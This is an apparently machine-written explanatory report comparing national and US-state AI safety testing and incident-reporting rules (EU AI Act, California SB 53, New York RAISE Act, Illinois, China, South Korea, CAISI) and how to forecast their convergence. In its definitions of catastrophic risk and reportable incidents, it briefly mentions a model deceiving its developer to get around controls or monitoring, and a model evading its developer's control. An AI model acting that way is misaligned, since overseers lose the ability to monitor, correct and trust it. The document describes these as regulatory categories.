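# Forecasting whether national AI safety testing requirements will converge or diverge

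## National AI testing rules and what it means for them to converge

National AI testing rules are the laws, executive orders and voluntary agreements that governments use to try to find out whether an advanced AI model is dangerous, usually before the public can use it. Nearly all date from 2023 or later. The European Union, several US states and the US federal government have each written their own, and these overlap but differ. Whether the rules become more alike matters to developers because they sell the same model almost everywhere, and to governments because a model that one country has barely checked can reach users in all the others.

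### Frontier models and the case for testing them early

The rules aim at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They power products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Sixteen companies adopted a similar definition in 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

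That works as a description but poorly as law, because the line moves with every new release. Legislators therefore mostly use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps). Some add a minimum revenue for the developer. Compute thresholds are attractive because developers can count operations, but a small, efficient model may turn out to be as dangerous as a large one. Governor Gavin Newsom raised that objection when he vetoed an early California bill in 2024, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

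AI models need testing before release because their abilities come from training on huge amounts of data, not from code written line by line, so developers learn what a model can do largely by trying it out. Some of these abilities are alarming. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, restricted the release of a model called Mythos that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. According to CSIS, this prompted the White House to explore government review of models before release, for the first time under the second Trump administration.

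Release is also hard to undo. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, though it cannot reverse harm already done. It cannot shut down an open-weight model after release, because anyone can download the model's numerical parameters and run a copy on their own machine.

Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous capabilities or failures before users get it. In the United States, a federal body called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and its second renaming, in 2026, made its official name the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Developers often give it a version of the model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model is capable of. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them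 on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent, the US standards agency NIST. Its remit covers "demonstrable risks", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute.

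### Testing duties, reporting duties and evaluation standards

A testing duty obliges a developer to find out what its model can do and how it might fail. It may leave the work to the developer, or it may call for third-party evaluation, meaning testing or auditing by a body independent of the developer. Lawmakers have gone back and forth on this. In both New York and California, CSIS found, they wrote an outside-evaluation requirement into a draft and then took it out before the governor signed, while Illinois kept one. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who helped to lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, has argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". (The code is a voluntary document through which providers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.)

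Testing duties usually come with a safety framework, a document in which the developer states which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts and what safeguards it applies. Each company that made the Seoul commitments promised to write one, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not bring below its own thresholds.

Incident reporting means telling a public authority, within a set time, about harm or a serious safety failure involving an AI system. In the frameworks that CSIS compared, deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, mostly depending on severity. A country could require incident reporting and still leave testing entirely voluntary.

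An evaluation standard is an agreed method for running, scoring and reporting a test, and it can exist without a law requiring it. Suppose a statute requires developers to test whether their models would help a novice make a pathogen. One company gives its model several hundred written questions and counts the correct answers. Another recruits volunteers, gives half of them the model and the other half only the internet, and compares how far each group gets in a laboratory. Both companies have obeyed the statute, but their results can't be compared. Researchers call the difference between the two groups uplift, and NIST's draft guide to measuring it is open for public comment until February 22, 2027.

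### Turning points, 2023 to 2026

- November 2023: at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety, with the United States and China both among them, as James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *Britain publishes 'Bletchley Declaration' on AI safety*.
- May 2024: at a second summit, in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks.
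- June 2024: the EU enacted its AI Act, which puts binding duties on the developers of the largest models.
- September and December 2025: California and then New York adopted the first US state laws on frontier models.
- May and June 2026: CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and President Trump followed with an executive order inviting developers to give the government early access to their models.

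US policy reversed in 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) covered the May agreements alongside reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. The June order did not include pre-clearance. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out interpreting its testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing.

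US practice has since come to differ from written law, so comparing countries by their statutes alone would miss some of what the US does. In early December the White House gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judged in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a new Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

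### Four levels of convergence

Rules converge when they become more similar, but how similar they must be to count as converged is a separate question. A manufacturer that wants to sell one car model in two countries illustrates the range of possible answers.

1. Shared goals. Both governments declare that a car should protect the people inside it in a crash. The manufacturer notices nothing, because neither government has told it to do anything.
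2. Shared duties. Both pass laws that oblige the manufacturer to crash-test the car before selling it. One law calls for a head-on collision with a wall, the other for a faster collision that catches only half the front. The manufacturer wrecks two sets of cars and may have to redesign the bumper for one market.
3. Shared test methods. Both countries adopt the same wall, the same speed, the same dummies and the same limits on injury. Engineers in either country can now read the other's results. Each authority still insists on its own test, so the manufacturer crashes the same car in the same way twice.
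4. Acceptance of each other's test results. The second authority takes the first one's report as good enough, and one crash opens both markets.

The fourth level is also called mutual recognition, an arrangement in which one authority accepts another's tests or approvals. It saves manufacturers the most money but requires the most from governments, since each must rely on officials it cannot dismiss, and its own citizens may be harmed if those officials are careless. The levels are only roughly ordered, because a government can accept results from a foreign test that differs from its own if it judges that the test protects people equally well.

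Many countries reached the first level, shared goals, at Bletchley. They affirmed that developers of frontier AI bear a particularly strong responsibility for its safety, including through testing and evaluation (beSpacific, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*). The same week, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, went further and agreed with leading companies to collaborate on testing the next generation of models (UK government, 2023). The UK government's statement on safety testing called for tests both before and after deployment. Shared goals can fade, though. CSIS points out that the summits after Seoul dropped "safety" from their titles, becoming the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in India.

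Most of the movement has been at the second level. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. It calls this an emerging global baseline, which overstates how global it is. Six of the nine are US state bills, of which one had been vetoed and two were still pending when CSIS wrote. Another is a proposal from Anthropic, and another is the set of company promises from Seoul. The EU's Code of Practice is the only government-backed regime from outside the United States, and China is not included. The comparison does show that the EU and a handful of American states ask for similar things.

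The EU and California apply their AI testing rules to different sets of companies. The EU's heaviest duties begin at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. California's law begins at 10^26 FLOP, and only for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. By CSIS's count, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above California's compute threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen between the two thresholds. So two jurisdictions can share a duty almost word for word while one applies it to several times as many models.

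Countries have made less progress on the third level. At Seoul, 27 nations committed to developing shared risk thresholds and working together on testing guidelines, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The American and British institutes have tested models jointly, and an international network of such institutes now publishes lists of good practice. Secrecy makes convergence harder. The June 2026 order told US agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and the voluntary testing framework that the White House finalized in August was still unpublished in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Close allies might share a classified test under an agreement, but other countries cannot adopt a method they are not allowed to read.

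As for the fourth level, in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports a senior official's explanation that the companies are American and Washington wants its own systems secure before partners get access. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The request concerned who tests first and did not reject British results. Still, authorities can hardly exchange test results if one of them cannot get the model, and the request showed that access is not assured even between two close allies with a record of joint testing.

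There is therefore no single answer to whether the rules will converge. The United States and Britain agree on goals and have run tests together, but they are a long way from mutual recognition. California and the EU impose similar duties, but their rules differ in scope. A useful question specifies the jurisdictions (countries, US states or the EU), the subject, such as testing or incident reporting, and the level of convergence, such as shared goals or mutual recognition.

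Some countries' testing rules can converge while staying far from those of others. If the EU, Britain and Japan settled on one set of tests while the United States and China each kept their own, the first three would form a bloc, a group of jurisdictions whose rules are close to one another and distant from those of another group. A forecaster could then report either convergence or divergence, depending on whether they counted only the agreements inside the bloc or looked only at the gap between the EU and the United States.

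### Putting a number on it

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number, such as 30 percent. Anyone can then check, over many forecasts, whether events given a 30 percent chance happened about three times in ten. Each forecast needs resolution criteria, a written test fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. Without them, someone who predicted that Britain and America would "cooperate on AI testing" could cite the joint evaluations, someone who predicted the opposite could cite the September request, and both could claim to be right.

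Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to learn from. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. If five of twenty past attempts to align national safety tests had ended in mutual recognition within ten years (the figures are invented), the base rate would be 25 percent. The forecaster would then adjust that estimate to account for how AI differs from those cases.

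Most of the argument is over which cases belong in the reference class. Cars are a natural but imperfect comparison. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the US road-safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards, whereas CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. A car also stays the same for years after its test, while developers replace their leading AI models every few months. Forecasters who see frontier models as consumer products will take their base rate from cars and electrical goods, while those who see them as military assets will look to technologies that governments guard from one another and will probably start with a lower estimate of convergence.

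## What each jurisdiction requires before a model is released

Most governments with rules for frontier models leave the testing to the company that built the model. They differ over who checks the company's work and whether anyone can stop a release. California and New York make the company publish what it did, and Illinois will add an outside auditor in 2028. In the EU, a regulator can demand access to a model and tell the company to withdraw it. China requires clearance before the public can use a model. The US federal government and Britain run their own tests, but only on models that developers agree to share.

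| Jurisdiction | Models in scope | Who tests | Who sees the results | Largest fine | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Over 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Developer | Public, with redactions | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York, from January 2027 | Same as California | Developer | Public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million | None on safety grounds |
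| Illinois, audits from January 2028 | Same as California | Developer; auditor checks compliance | Public and state, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million | None on safety grounds |
| EU, enforceable since August 2026 | Over 10^25 FLOP, or chosen by the Commission | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | EU AI Office | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Restriction, withdrawal, recall |
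| China, since August 2023 | Public generative AI services of any size | Developer, then regulator | Regulator | Depends on other laws | No public launch without filing |
| South Korea, since January 2026 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Developer | Science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Corrective orders |
| US federal government | Whatever developers share | CAISI | Government and developer | None | None through testing |
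| Britain | Whatever developers share | AISI | AISI and developer | None | None |

### California and New York: developers test and publish

Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its effective date as January 1, 2026. The statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to write, publish, and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including the point at which it would call a capability dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, and its use of outside assessors. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally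 every three months, of the risks from using its models inside the company.

The statute doesn't set a safety test or a passing score. A company breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, misleads people about that framework or fails to publish the required documents. The attorney general can then sue for up to $1 million per violation, but no state official can block a model's release. Companies can publish the report at the same time as the model, so outsiders may have no time to object before release.

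The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model has to contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Repeating information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere doesn't count.

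The law applies to every developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Under the statute, annual revenue affects only which duties apply, although CSIS treats revenue above $500 million as a further condition for coverage. Developers below that threshold must publish a basic report on each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers above it must also provide a framework and a summary of their risk assessment results.

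In May 2026, CSIS counted three models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The list is probably too short. It relies on outside estimates and omits Anthropic's Mythos, most likely because nobody outside the company could estimate its training compute. The statute requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is in scope. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, so California's threshold could start to change soon, though only the legislature can change it.

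Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains this light touch by pointing out that companies hold most of the technical expertise. The state therefore lets them design their own precautions, but makes them disclose the evidence and keeps the means to check it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, also defends compulsory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a law that holds companies to their own promises depends heavily on how good those promises are, and it gives their lawyers a reason to promise less. CSIS cites a rating by the nonprofit SaferAI in which every company's risk management was weak or very weak, and the best scored 34 percent.

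An early version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models, CSIS notes, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The legislature has since amended the act to resemble California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment adopted the $500 million revenue test and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still attributes to New York a $100 million compute-cost test and a threshold of 100 casualties. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no cost test and uses California's figure of 50.

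New York adds an office within its Department of Financial Services. From January 1, 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with that office and paying a share of its costs. This is closer to registration than licensing, because the statement covers ownership and contact details but not safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is very little for a company with $500 million in revenue. The office's power to write regulations may matter more. It can consider further reporting requirements, such as making developers submit their frameworks, so New York's rules could diverge from California's without new legislation.

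### Illinois: an outside auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. It copies California's thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. From January 1, 2028, it will require large developers to have an independent third party audit them every year.

The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, although the company may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within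 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may redact the report even if those officials ask to see it.

Illinois has gone further than any other state, but its auditors examine the company's compliance and need not test the model. For example, a developer's framework might allow release unless a model can guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen. If the developer released a model that helps with most of the steps, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance. An outside evaluator who tested the model might have been more concerned.

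Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states now have substantially harmonized laws that amount to a national compliance standard, because developers will offer the same models across the country. That seems right about duties, since a company that meets the Illinois requirements will have met most of the others. But the three laws don't make one company's results comparable with another's, so the states have reached the second level of convergence, shared duties, and have hardly started on the third, shared test methods.

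### The EU: testing under supervision

The EU's rules apply more widely. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of their training content. CSIS says these basic duties start at 10^23 FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

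The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so notification can come while the model is still in training. The provider may argue at that point that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. If the classification stands, *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to document its attempts to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

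Companies that sign the more detailed Code of Practice agree to bring in outside evaluators. CSIS describes exceptions for models similar to one already known to be safe and for companies that can't find qualified evaluators. Signatories give their reports to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. A company that declines to sign must still meet the Article 55 duties and prove compliance some other way.

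Two hypothetical models show how the thresholds differ. If a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model using 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the EU requires it to evaluate the model, mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain security, while California, New York and Illinois require nothing. If a start-up with $100 million in revenue trains a model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the EU imposes the same requirements, but California requires it only to publish a short description of the model, which need not include test results, and to report incidents.

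The EU's rules also cover a wider range of risks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, loss of human control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. No American state law on frontier models covers the last two.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Refusing a request for information is a separate offense.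 The strongest measure is in the European Commission's *Article 93*, which allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

Companies don't need the Commission's approval to launch a model, and the Commission may struggle to check what they tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. These include Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, the three models that CSIS found above California's threshold, so they have another eight months.

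The EU amended the Act on July 27, 2026, through the Digital Omnibus on AI (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). None of the eight changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) affects the 10^25 threshold or the testing duties on frontier models. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which are AI applications in sensitive fields such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, it postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028. It also eased the burden on mid-sized companies and banned apps that make fake nude images of real people.

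One of the Omnibus amendments made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include a chatbot from the model's developer. The amendments also clarified the office's powers to inspect companies remotely and on site. The Omnibus loosened the EU's rules for AI applications but strengthened supervision of the largest developers, so a forecaster who scored it simply as deregulation would misjudge the frontier rules.

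### China, South Korea and Japan

China requires a security assessment and a filing with regulators before the public gets access to any generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. These requirements come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. In practice, they cover nearly every public chatbot. There is no compute threshold, so a small model from a start-up goes through the same procedure as the largest. The measures exempt research and services that a company doesn't offer to the public.

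In China, the developer tests the model first, using a method far more specific than anything in American or European law. Under a 2024 technical document from the country's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), developers had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 at random, and show that at least 90 percent of the model's answers were acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a separate list of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a list it should answer. The developer submits its results to the provincial cyberspace office, which can run its own checks before the file goes to Beijing. Regulators publish the names of the services they have registered, but not the test results.

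The TC260 document covered 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medical advice. It did not include help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The committee discusses both in its AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, but that framework is guidance and carries no penalty. China has the strictest procedure of any jurisdiction here, but the tests it required mainly examined what a model would say to the public.

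South Korea's requirements are closer to California's. Its AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, and a decree under the act sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers of larger systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry, which can order a company to correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

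Japan's AI Promotion Act, in force since 2025, does not require testing or impose fines. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, which have a general duty to cooperate. A Japanese developer therefore faces stricter testing rules when it sells in Europe than at home.

### The United States and Britain: access by agreement

No US statute requires developers to submit models for testing. The government relies on agreements between CAISI and five companies, which CSIS lists as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The June 2026 executive order made this arrangement more formal but not compulsory, and an accord with AI companies followed in September. There is no compute threshold for which models CAISI tests. The government and the developer receive the results, but the public learns little because CAISI had stopped publishing its safety reports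 by the time ABC News looked into it.

CAISI can't block a model's launch, but other parts of the government have stronger tools. CSIS reports that on June 12 an export control directive blocked access to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, for anyone who wasn't a US citizen. The directive came under export law, outside the testing program, but a company deciding how much to show the government before its next release would probably consider it. "Voluntary" may therefore overstate how free that choice is.

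In early December, the White House demanded that frontier developers hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. If companies comply, American developers will have auditors without a federal law, and a year before Illinois requires them. This administration or the next could drop the demand as quickly as it was made.

Britain's AISI also tests models by agreement. In 2024 ministers promised legislation on the most powerful models, but they have since put it off, largely to keep the country attractive to AI companies and to stay in line with US policy. Another government can delay the institute's access, as the White House request in September about new OpenAI and Anthropic models showed. Parliament returned to the subject in November 2026, when the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*. The report isn't binding, but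 the government normally replies within two months, so its response should come in early 2027.

### Agreement on method, disagreement on scope

CSIS compared nine frameworks and concluded that they converge on how to govern a model but diverge on what to govern. Besides the four measures that all nine share, nearly all require security measures to protect the model's weights (the numerical parameters someone would need to copy it), and most protect whistleblowers.

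Lawmakers have also dropped the same requirements. The California bill that Newsom vetoed would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Most bans on releasing models judged too dangerous are gone too. According to CSIS, state lawmakers copy one another's bills and remove the most controversial provisions before they pass, so the bills become weaker and more alike. A forecast of "more convergence" would have been correct in 2025 and 2026, but it would have been little help in judging whether companies were testing more.

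The frameworks differ in scope. Most place duties only on developers, but the vetoed bill also covered companies that rent out computing power. The frameworks also differ on which models are large enough to be covered. American bills address only weapons, crime and cyberattacks, and loss of control, while the EU adds harm to society at large. American laws define a catastrophe by dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage, but the EU's definition of serious harm includes disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental damage.

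Publication is one of the four shared measures, but agreement on it is weaker than it looks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California requires disclosure to the public, while comparable disclosures under the AI Act go to regulators. A German who wants to know how a new model did in its risk tests may therefore learn more from a report that California requires than from anything the EU makes public.

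The nine frameworks are also not independent of one another, as CSIS itself explains, so they are weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than nine separately written texts would be. Yoshua Bengio supported the vetoed California bill and then chaired a working group on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped write both the code and the report that shaped California's law. The same few companies lobbied everywhere. President Biden's 2023 executive order supplied the compute threshold that most of the state bills use and gave the EU's negotiators a benchmark.

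China is the obvious test of the four shared measures, since nobody from its system took part. Chinese developers must assess and reduce risks, as two of the measures require, but they don't have to write a framework stating their own danger thresholds, and the public sees no test results. Chinese regulators decide what counts as acceptable before launch, while American and European laws have developers set their own thresholds and justify them afterwards.

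So China differs from the others on how to govern a model as well as on which models and risks to cover. On paper, its rules and California's would overlap only for a very large model offered to the public in both places, and the two governments would look for different failures. The CSIS finding doesn't hold worldwide, but it does hold for the EU and a group of American states. It also fits South Korea fairly well, which has a compute threshold and duties to assess and mitigate risks, though the results there go to a ministry.

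### Pending bills and federal preemption

The American state laws might not survive. The Trump administration wants preemption, a federal law that overrides state ones. Dunne (2026) recounts in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that Congress came close to passing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold federal money. Dunne credits the order with rolling back or narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it didn't stop New York or Illinois. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so for now preemption depends on Congress or the courts.

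Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the most developed proposal in Congress, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. It would adopt the main duties in the state laws and have CAISI license independent organizations to audit large developers. In return, it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. The draft would make outside assessment compulsory, whereas the EU lets manufacturers of high-risk applications declare their own products compliant, so Dunne considers the draft stricter than the EU's regime. That comparison is misleading for frontier models because, as Dunne concedes, general-purpose models fall under separate EU rules, and the code for those rules calls for outside evaluators in most cases.

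Whether US and EU requirements converge depends a good deal on which kind of federal preemption passes, if any. The Obernolte–Trahan version would keep the duties and apply them nationally, leaving American and European law about as close as they are today, or closer. A bare moratorium like the one the Senate rejected would remove the only binding American testing rules and leave the EU's without a counterpart. The state laws already include provisions for the first version. California's gives way wherever federal law preempts it. Illinois will let a company follow an equivalent federal rule instead of its own, but only if that rule also requires independent audits.

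Other proposals go further than the states have. The Senate bill that Hashim, Irwin and Ford examined would require approval before release, which would bring the US closer to China in procedure, though not in the risks it addresses. The FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors revised in November 2026, and the SAFE AI Act, which exists only in outline, are also pending. Senate talks have stalled, and opponents have blocked a bill on 45-day access to models. None of these proposals had become law by early December, and any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

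Michigan and Massachusetts also have pending bills. The Massachusetts bill follows California's closely. Michigan's bases its threshold on spending instead of FLOP. It would apply to a developer that has spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million on all its models over the past year. CSIS interprets this as an attempt to cover models like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost about $6 million to train. New York dropped a similar provision before its law was final. Australia's government has proposed a law, but it has not yet passed.

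## Who must report AI incidents, to whom and how fast

Testing before release doesn't catch every problem, so the EU and the three American states with frontier AI laws also require developers to report incidents that happen later. The deadlines are fairly similar, and a company could meet all of them by reporting everything within a day. The definitions of an incident differ much more. If an AI agent hacked a government database without hurting anyone, its developer would probably have to report it to the EU but would not have to report it to California.

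| Jurisdiction | What counts | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, under the Code of Practice | Death, serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights, disrupted critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | AI Office, sometimes national authorities too | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
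| California, since January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | Every developer above 10^26 FLOP | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to police or a similar body if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, from January 2027 | Close to California's list | Every frontier developer | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
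| Illinois, from January 2027 | Close to California's list | Every frontier developer | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| China, since November 2025 | Cybersecurity incidents above a set level of damage | Operator of the affected network | Usually the provincial cyberspace office | 1, 2 or 4 hours, depending on the operator |
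| South Korea | Hacking of an online service | The hacked company | Science ministry or its internet security agency | 24 hours |

### What counts as an incident

California's law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury. The second, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk (over 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage). The fourth, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

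The EU's list of reportable incidents is longer. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights, even if no one is injured.

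China has no incident law specific to frontier models. Its general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 1, 2025, apply to AI companies because they run networks. The rules sort incidents into four grades by damage, and companies must report those in the top three. For instance, they must report a leak of personal data on more than a million people or a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that finds illegal content to stop it, correct the model and inform the authorities, but set no deadline.

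South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest systems to monitor and respond to safety incidents, but it sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident. The 24-hour reporting rule comes from an older law on hacking.

These regimes differ most in how they treat near misses, in which something goes wrong but does no harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries, includes near misses among its main design questions, along with whether a regulator should run the reporting system. American pilots, for example, send their near-miss reports to NASA, which can't take away their licenses.

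Near misses are more common than disasters, and a regulator can learn from them before anyone dies. But large AI companies run so many agents that a loose definition of "near miss" could overwhelm a small regulator with trivial reports. Companies may also fear giving evidence to an agency that might later fine them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though it is too early to know whether that will hold in practice.

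### When the clock starts

Signatories of the EU code must send a first report within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. The AI Act itself gives no number of days for general-purpose models. Article 55 only requires a report "without undue delay", so developers that haven't signed the code have no firmer deadline. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* wrongly attributes the two-day and five-day deadlines to the Act.

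Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for reporting incidents to national authorities, but only for high-risk AI systems. These deadlines will matter mainly from December 2027, when the postponed high-risk rules begin to apply.

A first report under the code can be incomplete. Signatories must then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

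The American deadlines start at different points. California's statute, as reproduced in the legal database CounselStack, gives developers 15 days from "discovering" the incident. New York gives them 72 hours, the same as the EU's deadline for reporting data breaches. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the final version, signed on March 27, 2026, kept this shorter deadline but moved closer to California's law in other ways.

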